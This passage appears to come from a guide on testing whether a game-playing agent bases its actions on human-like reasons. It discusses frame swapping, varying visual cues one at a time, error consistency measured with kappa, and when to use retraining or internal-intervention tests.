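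Frame swapping should come next, because it needs no players and can expose an agent that mostly repeats its last action. If the agent passes, the tester can change one visual cue at a time, such as an enemy's shadow, the color of its uniform or the flash of its gun. Players' gaze and explanations can suggest which cues to try, but the tester should also include a few that people ignore, since the agent may depend on them.

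Clips for measuring error consistency are worth collecting once the agent is about as accurate as the players, because a difference in skill limits how high kappa can be. The same clips can include rare situations, as long as the training data had enough examples for the agent to learn from. The players' thinking times can also be recorded, but they can't be meaningfully compared with those of an agent that does the same computation for every frame.

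Tests that retrain an agent or intervene on its internals can usually wait until it has passed the easier tests, because an agent that ignores the cues people use does not meet the working definition of human-like reasons. A developer who only wants a convincing opponent can skip retraining and internal interventions, but someone who plans to train the agent further should run both kinds of test.
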